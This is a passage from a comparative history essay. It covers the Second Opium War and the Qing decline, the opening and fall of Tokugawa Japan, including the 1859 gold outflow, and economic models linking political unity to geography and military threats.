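After the treaty, British merchants sold less in China than they had hoped. In October 1856 Chinese police at Canton arrested the crew of the *Arrow*, a Chinese-owned ship with a British registration, and Britain used the incident to start another war. France joined after Qing officials executed a French missionary.

The allies took Canton in 1857 and then attacked the Dagu forts, which guarded the river route to Tianjin and Beijing. The Qing signed the Treaty of Tianjin in 1858, which opened more ports, let foreigners travel inland and allowed foreign envoys to live in Beijing. A tariff agreement that year legalized opium. But the court did not want envoys in the capital, and when a British squadron tried to force its way past Dagu in 1859, the garrison drove it off and inflicted heavy losses. It was the clearest Qing victory of either Opium War, and it shows that Qing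 gunners could stop British ships when they had good forts and the ships had to approach head-on.

The allies returned in 1860 with a much larger army, defeated the Qing outside Beijing and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. The emperor had already fled beyond the Great Wall. His brother signed the Convention of Beijing, which gave Britain the Kowloon peninsula opposite Hong Kong. Russia used the crisis to take Qing land north of Korea. Britain now had the permanent embassy that Macartney had asked for 67 years earlier. Opium imports from India rose to 76,000 chests in 1865.

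### Why the Qing were so far behind

Historians broadly agree on how the Qing lost the wars, but they agree less on why an empire that had once kept up with European armies no longer could.

Andrade argues in *The Gunpowder Age* that China had been at peace too long. Chinese armies kept improving their guns until the early 1700s, and in the seventeenth century they defeated both the Dutch and the Russians. From about 1760, after the Qing had destroyed the Junghars, they had few serious enemies and fell out of practice. Europe spent much of the same period at war, and Gough had fought Napoleon's armies in Spain. When China again had dangerous enemies after 1842, it modernized its forces fairly quickly, which suggests that its main problem had been a lack of reasons to innovate rather than a lack of ability.

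This is persuasive for armies but less so for ships. Andrade himself thinks Europeans were already ahead in ships and fortresses between 1550 and 1700, according to a review at Bookish.asia, and in 1840 the British won mostly with ships. The seventeenth-century battles are also weak evidence for the comparison, because the Dutch and Russian forces were small and far from home. The Qing did keep some military experience after 1760 by fighting the Gurkhas in the Himalayas in the early 1790s, though this was poor preparation for a British fleet.

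A shortage of money is another explanation. In 1712 the Kangxi emperor froze the number of people who owed the head tax, and his successors were proud of governing cheaply, which some economists attribute to the size of the empire. The population grew past 400 million by 1850, but the land tax that paid for most of the government grew much more slowly. This helps explain why the Daoguang emperor tended to send soldiers home as soon as he thought the war was over, and why the Qing did not buy a better navy after 1842. It explains less about the first months of the war, since in 1840 no amount of money could have bought them a modern fleet in time.

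British industry is the most obvious explanation for the victory, and it mattered most at the end of the war, when steamers such as the *Nemesis* finally gave the British a way to hurt Beijing. Britain could probably have beaten the Qing on the coast without steam. The two frigates that won at Chuanbi in 1839 were wooden sailing ships of a kind Nelson would have recognized, and only four of the 48 ships that arrived in 1840 were armed steamers. But getting the big guns up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang would have been much slower and riskier without steam, and if the guns had not reached Zhenjiang, the emperor might well have refused to sign a treaty.

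The explanations are compatible, since each fits a different part of the defeat. It is harder to explain why the Qing did so little between the wars. The Bookish.asia reviewer agrees with Andrade that the first war was too small a shock. The British had taken an island and some money and left, and the dynasty did not yet fear for its existence. Japanese readers quickly got hold of Chinese accounts of the war and saw it as a warning to Japan.

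### Seventy more years

The Qing came much closer to falling in the decade after 1842 than they had during the war, and the danger then came from inside China.

The Taiping Rebellion began in the south in 1850 or 1851 under Hong Xiuquan, a failed examination candidate who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers took Nanjing in 1853 and ruled a large part of the Yangtze valley from there until 1864. Macmillan's *Internal Problems* estimates that some 20 million people died, and History Answers' *How many died in the Chinese Taiping Rebellion* gives 20 to 30 million or more. Most probably died of hunger and disease. Even the lower figure is about a thousand times the highest estimate of Chinese casualties in the first Opium War.

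Macmillan's textbook explains the rebellion mainly by pressure on land. Farms shrank as the population grew, wages fell, and neighbors fought over water and tenancies. Foreigners also played some part. Hong took his religion from a Christian tract he was given in Canton, and many porters and boatmen in the south lost their work when trade moved from Canton to Shanghai after 1842. But neither would have caused a war on that scale if the countryside had been prosperous.

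In the early 1860s the outsiders helped keep the Qing in power. Britain and France had just won treaties that only a working government in Beijing could honor, and Western officers led Chinese troops against the Taiping around Shanghai. But Chinese provincial armies did most of the fighting, and they funded it with new local taxes that Beijing never fully controlled. According to Wikipedia's *Taiping Rebellion*, the Qing won decisively, but the war badly damaged their "fiscal and political structure."

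A revolt broke out in the city of Wuchang on 10 October 1911, and the last emperor, a small boy, abdicated on 12 February 1912, after 268 years of Manchu rule (dates from Rhoads, *The 1911 Revolution*). No foreign army took part. Historians of the revolution therefore start from Chinese politics, though they stress different things. Rhoads writes about the division between Manchus and the Han Chinese majority. The boy's father, Zaifeng, had a good reputation as a reformer when he became regent in 1908, as Rhoads notes in *Zaifeng and the “Manchu Ascendency”*, but he concentrated power in his own family and appointed a mostly Manchu cabinet.

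Esherick, in *Reform and Revolution in China*, puts more weight on the reforms. The dynasty's last decade of reforms gave merchants, landowners and young officers new ways to organize. It also raised costs for the poor, who rioted in Changsha in 1910, and the elites eventually joined the revolution partly to keep order. Zheng, in *The Politics of Rights and the 1911 Revolution in China*, begins with Sichuan, where a mass movement rose in the summer of 1911 against the government's plan to nationalize private railways. The protesters used a new language of rights and popular sovereignty.

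Foreign pressure was an indirect cause of all of this. The Qing undertook their reforms largely because foreign powers had kept defeating them, most painfully Japan in 1895 and an alliance of eight powers that occupied Beijing in 1900. They planned to build the railways with foreign loans, so nationalization looked like a sale to foreigners. The soldiers who mutinied at Wuchang belonged to the New Army, which the dynasty had created to fight foreign armies. Without the defeats there might have been no such army, and probably no revolution of this kind in 1911.

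But defeat alone had not been enough to bring down the dynasty. In 1900 the court fled Beijing while foreign troops looted the city, a worse humiliation than anything in 1842, yet China's elites kept giving the emperor money and loyalty. By 1912, Zheng writes, the same people were speaking for a republic.

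## Tokugawa Japan and a fall that foreign pressure set off

The Tokugawa shogunate signed a treaty with Commodore Perry in 1854, without fighting him, and fell fourteen years later. The Qing dynasty lasted seventy years after its first treaty with Britain. Japanese opponents overthrew the shogunate, and some of them had at first demanded war against all Westerners.

Decades ago, historians gave up the explanation that Japan had shut itself off from the world and could not survive the first contact.

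### A country with four gates

Toby argued in *State and Diplomacy in Early Modern Japan* (1984) that the shoguns had a real foreign policy, which strengthened their claim to rule and kept Japan safe in an unstable region. He concluded that Japan "remained integrated into the East Asian region to a significant degree" (quoted in Wigen, *Japanese Perspectives on the Time/Space of 'Early Modernity'*, 2000).

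Trade and news reached Japan through Nagasaki and the domains of Tsushima, Satsuma and Matsumae. The lords of the three domains each held a trading monopoly from the shogun as a kind of fief, in return for service, according to Arano's *Foreign Relations in Early Modern Japan*. Korea sent twelve embassies to the shogun between 1607 and 1811, and the Ryukyu kingdom (now Okinawa) sent eighteen between 1634 and 1850. *A New Interpretation of the Bakufu's Refusal to Open the Ryukyus* explains that Satsuma invaded Ryukyu in 1609 but left it some autonomy because its ties to China were useful. The shogunate used Ryukyu's subordination to raise its own prestige.

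These rules were aimed partly at the Japanese lords. Tokugawa Ieyasu, the first shogun of the line, had beaten his rivals in 1600 but left them in charge of their own lands. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *Japan and the World, 1450–1770*, he and his successors controlled foreign relations themselves so that no lord could gain trading profits, new weapons or foreign allies.

The word *sakoku*, meaning "closed country", came into use only around 1801, when Russians and other Westerners were already sending ships to test the policy. Shogunal officials then began to describe the policy as a sacred law of the dynasty's founders. In their 1845 reply to the Dutch king, they said that Japan had diplomatic relations with Korea and Ryukyu and commercial relations with China and the Netherlands, and that ancestral law allowed no others. Matsukata treats this reply as one of the last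 steps in turning custom into law. Officials could cite the law to refuse foreign envoys, but a shogun who opened the ports would now be breaking his ancestors' command.

### What the warnings achieved

In 1808 the British warship *Phaeton* sailed into Nagasaki harbor and made threats. After more trouble with British sailors, the shogunate issued the expulsion order of 1825, which told coastal officials to send unfamiliar ships away "without a second thought," in the translation from the Japan Society's *No Second Thought Decree*. In 1837 officials drove off the *Morrison*, an American merchant ship trying to bring home Japanese castaways.

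News of the Opium War led the shogunate to soften this order in 1842. The shogunate asked the Dutch to tell other countries, but Dutch ministers feared that Westerners would take the new order as a sign that Japan was opening. They kept quiet about it until 1851, and then stressed that Japan's isolation would continue.

The Dutch wanted to keep their monopoly on Western trade with Japan, and they dreaded a war in which they would have to choose between Japan and Britain. In an 1844 letter, their king described what had happened to China and advised, "Soften your laws against foreigners, or fortunate Japan may be destroyed by war." He claimed to be free of political self-interest. The magistrate of Nagasaki, Izawa Masayoshi, was not convinced, and apparently wrote that the Dutch were always sly and liked to make themselves intermediaries. But he also wrote that Britain and France wanted trade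 rather than territory, and that a violent response could have unimaginable results.

Dutch news was also less complete than it looked. The special reports covered many countries from 1846 and included rumors of Perry's expedition, according to the University of Tokyo's *Tell us of the Opium War* (2013). But in 1850 the Dutch played down the military side of the American plans, and in June 1851 their colonial government in Batavia decided to keep one such plan secret to spare the Japanese "unnecessary anxiety."

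In 1852 the Dutch finally sent a clear warning and a draft treaty for Japan to use as a model, along with a new head of the Nagasaki post, the lawyer Jan Hendrik Donker Curtius. The magistrate would not take the letter until Edo agreed to receive it in a blank envelope with no reply expected. Officials in Edo took the warning seriously but doubted that the Dutch were being unselfish, since the Dutch would be the first to lose if Japan opened its ports. The officials suspected a British plot. That November the shogunate told Donker Curtius it considered the matter closed.

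Without the Dutch warnings, someone might well have fired on Perry. In the 1840s officials discussed reinstating the 1825 order to fire on foreign ships, and Matsukata thinks the Dutch king's letter helped persuade them that doing so could bring a war Japan would lose.

Disagreement among officials may help explain why ten years of warnings led to so little else. According to the Association for Asian Studies, some wanted to accommodate the foreigners until Japan was strong enough to resist, while others argued that any concession would show weakness and encourage restless lords to rebel. The second group was largely right about the lords, although refusing Perry might have been even more dangerous.

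### Perry and Harris

Perry anchored four warships, two of them steamers, off Uraga at the entrance to Edo Bay on 8 July 1853 and refused to move to Nagasaki. In 1840 the British had sailed past Canton in much the same way to put pressure on Beijing. Edo had about a million people and received much of its food by sea, so a fleet in the bay could have starved the city as well as shelled it.

Perry handed over a letter from the American president that asked for trade, supplies and help for castaways. He wrote that the president felt only friendship for Japan but was grieved by its treatment of shipwrecked sailors, and he let the Japanese know that he might return in the spring with a much larger force. Then he sailed away. Dejima Tokyo's *Jan Hendrik Donker Curtius* remarks that the visit unnerved the government despite the Dutch warning. Within weeks, agents of the lord of Hizen, whose domain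 lay near Nagasaki, were asking the Dutch what a warship cost, and the shogunate soon ordered seven.

Abe Masahiro, the head of the shogunate's senior council, had the president's letter translated and sent it to all the lords for their opinions. This broke sharply with the past, since foreign affairs had been the shogun's business for two centuries. Abe probably wanted the lords to share responsibility for an unpopular decision. Most disliked the American requests, but few wanted to fight, and their replies gave him no policy to follow. He had also shown the lords that he did not know what to do, and they would expect him to ask again.

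Perry returned early in 1854 with more ships, and on 31 March the shogunate signed the Treaty of Kanagawa. The treaty opened two small ports, Shimoda and Hakodate, where American ships could buy wood, water, food and coal, and it promised help for shipwrecked crews. It did not open Japan to ordinary trade. In *Reconsidering the Yokohama "Gold Rush" of 1859*, Bytheway and Chaiklin (2016) call it "innocuous enough" and blame Japan's later troubles on the commercial treaties.

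By 1856 most of the shogunate's leaders no longer believed they could keep trade out. A book excerpt on the blog Far Outliers (2021) describes a council meeting that year at which nearly everyone wanted to open the country quickly. Only Abe held back, worried about the domains and "fanatical patriots." The following year the Dutch passed on another warning, based on the British attack on Canton. *Seigaku tozen to Chugoku jijo*, a study of how news of China reached Japan, reports that the Dutch also complained of conceit and condescension in the shogunate's letters to foreigners.

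Townsend Harris, the first American consul in Japan, argued that British and French fleets would come from China and ask for much more than he did. On 29 July 1858 the shogunate signed his treaty. The *Treaty of Amity and Commerce* (text in "The World and Japan" Database) was to open Kanagawa and Nagasaki to trade in July 1859, Niigata in 1860 and Hyogo (now Kobe) in 1863. Americans could live in these ports and deal with Japanese of any class without going through officials. American consuls would try Americans accused of crimes against Japanese. An attached tariff fixed the duties on foreign goods, and neither side could ask for revision before July 1872. The Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France signed similar treaties within months.

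Harris's treaty was milder than those imposed on China. It banned the import of opium and let Japan buy warships and hire experts in the United States. It also allowed foreigners to sell munitions only to the Japanese government and to one another, so on paper the shogunate still controlled the weapons trade. The treaty called the shogun "His Majesty the Tycoon" and left out the emperor in Kyoto.

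### Three gold coins for the price of one

Two clauses on money did the most immediate damage. One let foreign coins pass for an equal weight of Japanese coins of the same kind, and required the shogunate to exchange them on those terms for a year after each port opened. The other let anyone export Japanese gold and silver coins.

The standard gold coin was the koban, with a face value of one ryō. The shogunate had decreed that four silver coins called ichibu would buy one koban, though the silver in them was worth much less abroad than the gold in a koban. It could set this rate because Japan had so little foreign trade. The American Numismatic Society's *Gold Coinage in Pre-Meiji Japan* explains that a government in a nearly closed economy could overvalue one metal without driving the other out of circulation.

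The bullion dealer BullionStar reports that a koban held about 6.3 grams of gold, and that a Mexican silver dollar, the usual trading coin in East Asia, held 24.5 grams of silver. It also reports that a gram of gold cost about 15.5 grams of silver outside Japan.

Before the new rules, the shogunate gave one ichibu for a dollar. A trader could exchange four dollars for four ichibu, and those for one koban. The koban's 6.3 grams of gold were worth about 98 grams of silver abroad (6.3 × 15.5), or about four dollars, so he gained nothing.

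By weight, however, a dollar equaled about three ichibu. Under the treaty, a trader could change the same four dollars into twelve ichibu and then into three koban, which contained 18.9 grams of gold. Abroad, this gold was worth about 293 grams of silver, or twelve dollars. A gram of gold therefore cost 5.2 grams of silver in Japan, about a third of the price elsewhere. Freight and other costs reduced the profit, but a trader who could nearly triple his money on one voyage had little reason to buy tea instead.

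Shogunal officials saw the danger and, just before the ports opened, issued a much heavier silver coin so that a dollar, exchanged by weight, would again be worth only one ichibu. The British and American representatives protested that this broke the treaty, and the shogunate withdrew the coin within weeks.

Most of the trade took place at Yokohama, which the shogunate had prepared in place of Kanagawa, across the bay. *The Japanese Gold Rush of 1859* describes the port as a fishing village of twenty or thirty huts on a mud bank beside a swamp. Most of the gold left within about six months, from late summer 1859 to early 1860.

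Estimates of how much gold left Japan vary widely. Takahashi (2020), in *The Economics of Gold Coin Outflow in 1860s*, traces them back to 1890, when Sakatani Yoshirō put the loss at 20 million ryō. A cautious modern estimate is at least 200,000 ryō a year, or 100,000 koban (630 kilograms of gold) over six months. The low figure looks more plausible, because Japan's entire coinage had a face value of only some tens of millions of ryō, and Sakatani's estimate would mean that a large part of it left through one new port in a few months.

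Even if the outflow was fairly small, the remedy affected everyone who used money. In 1860 the shogunate cut the gold in a new koban to about 1.9 grams. Four ichibu now bought less than a third as much gold as before, which brought the Japanese price of gold roughly into line with the world price and ended the easy profits. The old koban still contained 6.3 grams, so the shogunate raised their official value to more than three ryō each. Anyone who held old koban now had over three times as much money, and the shogunate also minted large amounts of new coin.

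Prices rose steeply in the following years, partly because of the recoinage. Foreign merchants also bought up raw silk and tea, the shogunate and the domains spent heavily on weapons, and the harvest of 1866 was poor. But Japanese consumers could see that life had become more expensive after the foreigners arrived, and they blamed the government that had let them in. In 1866 crowds in Osaka and Edo broke into the shops of rice dealers.

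### From a treaty to a civil war

The shogun's full title meant roughly "barbarian-subduing general," and in theory he received it from the emperor. Emperors had had almost no say in government for centuries. But in the spring of 1858 Hotta Masayoshi, who had succeeded Abe as head of the council, went to Kyoto to ask Emperor Kōmei to approve the Harris treaty. He expected to get the emperor's consent easily and hoped it would silence the lords who objected. The emperor refused and told him to consult the lords again.

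Ii Naosuke, who became the shogunate's chief minister that June, let his negotiators sign anyway. He was probably right that the country could not safely refuse, but his colleagues had just asked for the emperor's consent, and signing without it looked like disobedience. Ii also settled a dispute over the next shogun against the wishes of several powerful lords, then punished more than a hundred of his opponents and had some executed. In March 1860 samurai from the domain of Mito, with one from Satsuma, killed him outside the shogun's castle.

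His successors tried to win the court back. They arranged a marriage between the young shogun Iemochi and the emperor's sister, and promised to expel the foreigners within ten years. In 1862 they relaxed the rule that had made the lords spend every other year in Edo and leave their families there as virtual hostages. The lords went home, and many of the most ambitious samurai went to Kyoto, where the emperor was. In 1863 Iemochi became the first shogun in more than two hundred years to visit Kyoto. Under pressure from the court, he named 25 June as the date for expelling the foreigners, though his officials did not intend to carry it out.

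Chōshū, a domain at the western end of the main island, took him at his word and fired on American, French and Dutch ships in the strait of Shimonoseki. In September 1864 British, French, Dutch and American warships destroyed its batteries. The Western powers held the shogunate responsible, and that October it agreed to pay three million dollars for Chōshū's attacks, which it had tried to avoid. In 1866 it also had to accept lower import duties. At home, the shogunate looked too weak to expel the foreigners, and it was paying them for Chōshū's attempt to do so.

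Satsuma had learned the same lesson a year before Chōshū, when a British squadron bombarded its main town, Kagoshima, after Satsuma samurai killed an English merchant. Leaders in both domains concluded that Japan could not yet expel the foreigners by force. They began buying Western weapons and kept the slogan "revere the emperor, expel the barbarians" mainly to use against the shogunate. In 1865 Satsuma bought thousands of rifles at Nagasaki for Chōshū, which could not buy them openly. The Harris treaty should have stopped such sales, but the shogunate could not watch every merchant in an open port. The Tokugawa had restricted foreign trade for two centuries partly to keep the domains from buying foreign weapons.

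Satsuma and Chōshū, old rivals, made a secret alliance early in 1866. That summer the shogunate attacked Chōshū, Satsuma refused to take part, and Chōshū's smaller but better-armed forces won. The shogun, Iemochi, died during the campaign. His successor, Yoshinobu, gave his powers back to the emperor in November 1867, probably hoping to keep his lands and lead a new council of lords. On 3 January 1868 troops from Satsuma and its allies seized the palace gates and had the young emperor Meiji proclaim the restoration of imperial rule. Later that month some 5,000 men, mostly from Satsuma and Chōshū, defeated a shogunal army about three times as large near Kyoto. Edo surrendered in the spring, and the last of Yoshinobu's supporters gave up in June 1869.

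French officers had trained part of the shogun's army, and British diplomats were friendly with Satsuma. But neither side invited foreign troops, and the Western powers declared themselves neutral. In Mexico, discontented local rulers had joined the outsiders against the center, whereas Satsuma and Chōshū had fought the outsiders and lost, and they gathered support against the shogunate by accusing it of giving in to foreigners.

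### Strains older than Perry

The shogunate had serious problems long before 1853. Its income came mainly from rice taxes that no longer covered its spending, and since the late seventeenth century it had often raised money by minting coins with less metal in them. This practice produced the overvalued ichibu, so the shogunate was partly responsible for the gold crisis of 1859. Many samurai were in debt to merchants who officially ranked below them. Able men from lower samurai families, who later led the movement in Chōshū and Satsuma, had little hope of high office.

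Famine struck in the 1830s, and in 1837 a former shogunal police official, Ōshio Heihachirō, led a revolt in Osaka that burned much of the city. A few years later the senior councillor Mizuno Tadakuni tried to bring the land around Edo and Osaka under direct shogunal control. The shogunate was already too weak to push the plan through against the landholders' protests, and Mizuno lost his office in 1843.

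But no lord rebelled in the 1830s or 1840s, and the shogunate survived the severe test of the famine with its authority over the lords mostly intact. Satsuma and Chōshū had fought on the losing side in 1600 and had been left out of the central government ever since. Their resentment led to no war for more than 250 years, then to one within fifteen years of Perry's arrival. The older strains explain why the shogunate had so little money and so few allies when the foreign crisis came, but not why it fell in 1868. Without foreign pressure, it would probably have lasted decades longer, perhaps after another round of reforms.

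### What replaced the shogunate

Perry and Harris wanted ports and had no plan to overthrow the shogunate. A stable shogunate that kept its treaties would have suited Western governments best. But the shogunate justified its power by claiming to protect the country, and the treaties showed that it could not. Its opponents could obey the emperor instead, and the domains gave them armies and treasuries. Under these conditions, an outsider can end a regime without conquering any territory or even wanting the regime to end.

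The new leaders kept the treaties they had condemned the shogun for signing. They also abolished the domains, which no shogun had managed to do. In March 1869 the lords of Satsuma, Chōshū and two other domains offered their lands to the emperor, and in 1871 the government replaced all the domains with prefectures. It then introduced a conscript army and a national land tax. At the end of 1871 a large mission left for the United States and Europe, partly to prepare for the treaty revision that Harris's treaty allowed from July 1872. The mission came back without new treaties, and foreign consuls kept their courts in Japan until 1899. Japan regained full control of its tariffs only in 1911.

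By then Japan had defeated China and Russia. The country had become stronger, but many of its people had suffered for it, including samurai who lost their stipends in the 1870s. The new government also did away with the old gates, taking over the Ainu lands in the north as Hokkaido in 1869 and abolishing the Ryukyu kingdom in 1879.

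## Whether unity makes an order easier to bring down

Side by side, the four cases look like this.

| | Aztec Empire | Inca Empire | Qing China | Tokugawa Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was the outsider known? | No contact before 1517 | No contact before 1528 | Yes, from long trade | Yes, mostly through the Dutch |
| Warnings | About two years | About four years | The emperor's own, in 1793 | Dutch reports from 1842 |
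| Local allies of the outsider | Tens of thousands | Thousands, mostly after Cajamarca | None in battle | None, but domestic rivals overthrew the shogunate |
| Epidemics | Smallpox during the war | Perhaps one in the 1520s, cause disputed | None that helped the invaders | None that affected the outcome |
| Gap in arms | Very large | Very large | Large, mostly at sea and on rivers | Large at sea |
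| From first serious clash to fall | 1520 to 1521, about one year | 1532 to 1533, about one year | 1839 to 1912, 72 years | 1853 (no battle) to 1868, over 14 years |

The Qing ran the most closely administered of the four empires, and it fell slowest. If unity made an order fragile, it should have fallen fastest. Qing officials had once watched the whole coast for smuggled rhubarb, and the dynasty lasted 72 years after its first naval battle with Britain. The Mexica mostly left conquered rulers in place, and they lost their empire about a year after serious fighting began.

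This comparison is a little unfair because the outsiders wanted different things. The Spaniards came to govern, while the British and the Americans wanted ports, and a ruler who signs a treaty usually stays in power. Four cases with so many differences cannot isolate the effect of unity.

Unity could still make an order easier to bring down. An outsider who faces a single center may have to win only once, and one victory, at Cajamarca, was nearly enough for Pizarro. A government with no rivals nearby may also stop improving its army. But a unified order can spend the taxes of a whole region on defending one threatened border. Economists have tried to work out when that advantage outweighs the weaknesses.

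### An empire on a line

Between the years 0 and 1800, a single authority ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 years. Europe had 37 states in 600 and 114 by 1300. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) attributes the difference to where each region's enemies came from. Before 1800, every major invasion of China came from the north. Western Europe faced Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south, and Magyars and others from the east.

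In their model, a continent is a line of length 1 with people spread evenly along it, all paying the same tax. Invaders arrive at one end or at both, and they do less damage the further inland they go. Each state on the line picks a place for its capital and decides how large an army to pay for. The army is strongest at the capital and weaker further away:

- Damage at distance t from the frontier = Λ − αt
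- Military strength at distance t from the capital = M − βt²
- Cost of the army = θM²

None of these can fall below zero. Λ is the size of the threat, M is the size of the army, and α, β and θ are fixed numbers. Because the distance from the capital is squared, a place twice as far away loses four times as much protection. Long marches did need disproportionately more porters. Shen Kuo, an eleventh-century Chinese scholar, reckoned that a soldier with one porter could march for 18 days, but that a 31-day march took three porters per soldier.

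An army stops an invasion at the first point where its strength matches the damage the invasion can still do, and everyone beyond that point is safe. If too small a share of the continent is safe, the people revolt and every government on the line falls. Rulers want as much money as possible, so they protect just enough people to prevent this.

For example, suppose that α and θ are 1, β is 4, the whole continent pays 1 in taxes, and four fifths of it must be safe. A single threat of size 1 arrives from the left. An empire can give up the first fifth of the line. It puts its capital at 0.2, where the damage has shrunk to 0.8, so it needs an army of 0.8. The army costs 0.64 (0.8²), which leaves the empire 0.36. A state that ruled only the left half of the line would need the same army but collect only 0.5 in taxes, which would not cover the cost.

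If the single threat is replaced by two threats of 0.5, one from each end, the empire can give up the outer tenth of the line on each side, beyond which the damage has shrunk to 0.4. The best place for its capital is the middle, 0.4 away from both points it has to hold, and over that distance its army loses 0.64 in strength (4 × 0.4²). It therefore needs an army of 1.04, which costs 1.08, more than all the taxes it collects. Two states with capitals at 0.1 and 0.9 would each need an army of only 0.4, at a cost of 0.16. Each would spend somewhat more than that, because it would also want the other's land, but each has 0.5 to spend.

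The two small threats bankrupt the empire but not the two states, even though together they equal the one large threat. Ko and colleagues conclude that an empire copes better than several states with danger from one side, but worse with danger from two sides if armies lose strength quickly over distance.

An empire can deal with distance by keeping a second army at its far end, but sharing out its forces this way may split it into several states. Ko and colleagues argue that the central army must stay strong enough to deter the other commanders from rebelling, and they get much the same results when their model includes these additional armies. China's Tang emperor Xuanzong gave his frontier generals great power in the eighth century, and in 755 the strongest of them, An Lushan, revolted. The Roman emperor Diocletian divided his empire among four rulers, and soon after he retired, they and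 their successors were fighting one another.

### Attacks, capitals, taxes and population

Ko and colleagues tested the model on Chinese records from 220 BC to 1839, comparing the number of nomadic attacks in each decade with whether one government ruled China. Each additional attack in a decade was associated with a chance of unity 1.2 percentage points lower in that decade and about 2 points higher in the next. The effect builds up because unity tends to persist from one decade to the next. In the long run, one more attack per decade was associated with a chance of unity 6.3 to 8.3 points higher. China had about 2.5 attacks per decade on average.

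Cause and effect are hard to separate here, since nomads may have preferred to attack when China was divided. The paper tried to get around this by predicting attacks from droughts and floods, which drove nomads to raid. The estimate rose to about 20 points, but the paper warns against relying on it because bad weather could have affected Chinese unity in other ways, such as by ruining harvests.

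The location of capitals fits the model well. If a severe threat comes from one side, the capital should be near that frontier, not in the middle. Either Beijing or Chang'an, both in the north, was the capital for 1,187 of the 1,418 years in which one government ruled China. Under the Han dynasty, only about 4% of the population lived in the region around Chang'an. Roman emperors likewise spent less time in Rome as their frontiers became more dangerous.

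Taxes in China were much lower than in Europe. In 1750 the Chinese government collected 11.8 grams of silver per person, against an average of 58 grams in the European states in the paper's data. This was 6% of the cost of bare subsistence in China and 27% in Europe. In the model, an empire can keep its subjects quiet with low taxes, which may be cheaper than protecting them all. Rival states threaten one another, so they must pay for large armies in any case.

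An empire's low taxes leave families more to spend on raising children, so its population should grow faster in peacetime. But the empire protects no more people than it needs to, which leaves more people exposed when an invader breaks through. Ko and colleagues therefore expect a unified China to have had larger swings in population than a divided Europe.

The population record is roughly consistent with this. China lost about 30 million people, a third of its population, between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol conquest, and perhaps another quarter when the Mongol dynasty fell. After the fall of Rome, Europe as a whole had only one comparable collapse, the Black Death. But the main comparison rests on estimates for just 14 dates, and early population figures are rough. The Black Death also weakens the contrast, because it killed people in divided Europe without an invasion.

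Ko and colleagues' model could be extended to the Opium War, which they do not cover, by treating the British fleet as a threat from a new side. Their data end in the year the war began. The Qing capital, though well placed to watch the steppe, was badly placed to defend Canton. A separate southern state with its capital on the Yangtze would have had a stronger reason to guard the coast, but it would have had less money, and the British ships were better than anything it could have built in 1840.

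The model deals with whether a government can pay for its defense and how many people suffer when that defense fails, which is different from whether outsiders bring the government down. China usually reunified after a collapse, often under the people who had invaded it.

### Why the West pushed Japan together

In *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018) ask why Japan built a modern state after 1850 but China, which had been much more centralized, did not. They argue that the same foreign threat had opposite effects because the two countries were so different in size.

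The danger to China had come from the north for two thousand years. After 1842 it also came from the sea, and Russia replaced the nomads as the danger on land. In 1858, while Britain and France were attacking, the Qing gave Russia some 600,000 square kilometers north of the Amur River to avoid a war on two fronts. In 1874 two leading Qing officials, Zuo Zongtang and Li Hongzhang, disagreed openly about whether to defend the land frontier or the coast first.

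Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng's 2016 draft uses a numerical example to show how large the effect of size can be. It gives China a length of 18, for its provinces, and Japan a length of 2, for its two main regions. Each country collects 10 in taxes per unit of length, and its government pays a fixed cost of 10 in addition to the cost of its army. In this example, military strength falls linearly with distance.

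China starts with a northern threat of 20. By the draft's formulas, it needs an army of 18.4, which costs about 44 including the fixed cost, and it collects 180 in taxes. If a threat of only 2 then appears at the other end, a single government needs an army of 78, because it has to defend both ends from somewhere near the middle. That costs about 620, more than three times its taxes. Two governments could divide the country, pay about 44 and 10, and still run a large surplus.

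Japan's situation is the reverse. Each half of the country collects 10 and pays 10 in fixed costs, so neither has anything left for an army. Once the foreign threat grows large enough to require one, both halves lose money. A single government collects 20, pays the fixed cost once, and has 10 left to defend the country.

The result for Japan depends heavily on the fixed cost, which was chosen to keep revenue near zero. With a fixed cost of 5, two Japanese governments could survive a modest threat. The result for China is more robust because most of the cost there comes from distance.

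The model also covers reform. A government that wants to survey land, build railways or start schools must be strong enough in every district to overcome resistance. A unified Japan needed that strength for defense anyway, so reform required little more. Splitting China in two would have left the interior weakly governed. In the draft's example, reform there is worthwhile if it triples incomes but not if it raises them by half, so officials who were unsure of the benefits had good reason to disagree.

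This fits much of what happened. The Qing never fully took back the powers their provinces gained during the Taiping Rebellion. Crowds attacked missionaries and resisted telegraph lines, and in 1877 the authorities tore up China's first working railway amid local unrest. In Japan, both sides in the civil war wanted a stronger central government. The Meiji government also readily admitted mistakes. It cut the new land tax from 3% to 2.5% of the land's value when farmers could not pay, and crushed the revolts that continued.

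But the model leaves out the politics of both countries, such as the Qing court's fear of its Han Chinese subjects and the old grudges of Satsuma and Chōshū. Two countries are also very few to test a theory on, especially when the theorists already know how both turned out. They offer further cases, including Anglo-Saxon England, which united under Viking attack in the ninth and tenth centuries. They also concede that a strong enough invader can overrun a divided country before it has time to unite.

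In Japan, at least, foreign pressure helped cause unity. The shogun directly ruled only about 15% of the country and had no national treasury or army. After this loose order fell in 1868, a much more unified one replaced it.

### Rivals and guns

Between 1492 and 1914, Europeans conquered or colonized more than 80% of the world, according to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?* The economic historian Philip Hoffman thinks Europe's disunity was a large part of the reason. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), he starts from the fact that gunpowder weapons came from China and armies all over Eurasia used them well, yet Europeans dominated the technology by the 1700s.

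Many other regions had constant wars, as the historian Walter Scheidel points out in his review of Hoffman's later book (Scheidel 2017), so Hoffman needed a more specific explanation than competition. He modeled war as a winner-take-all tournament in which a ruler who spends more is more likely to win and armies improve their weapons by using them.

In the simplest version, two rulers fight for a prize P, and each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total military effort. If a unit of effort costs the first ruler c₁ and the second c₂, the total effort is P / (c₁ + c₂). Suppose the prize is worth 100, entering the war costs 10, and effort costs each ruler 1 per unit. Each then buys 25 units and expects to gain 15. If effort costs one of them 4 per unit instead, he expects to lose 6 by fighting, so he stays out. The stronger ruler then has no war to fight, so he has no reason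 to spend much on weapons.

Unity could weaken an order over the long run, because a ruler who has defeated everyone nearby has also ended the competition that kept his army up to date. Japan's lords, for example, took up firearms enthusiastically during the civil wars of the sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa victory they had little reason to improve these weapons, and by 1853 the shogunate had nothing to match Perry's ships.

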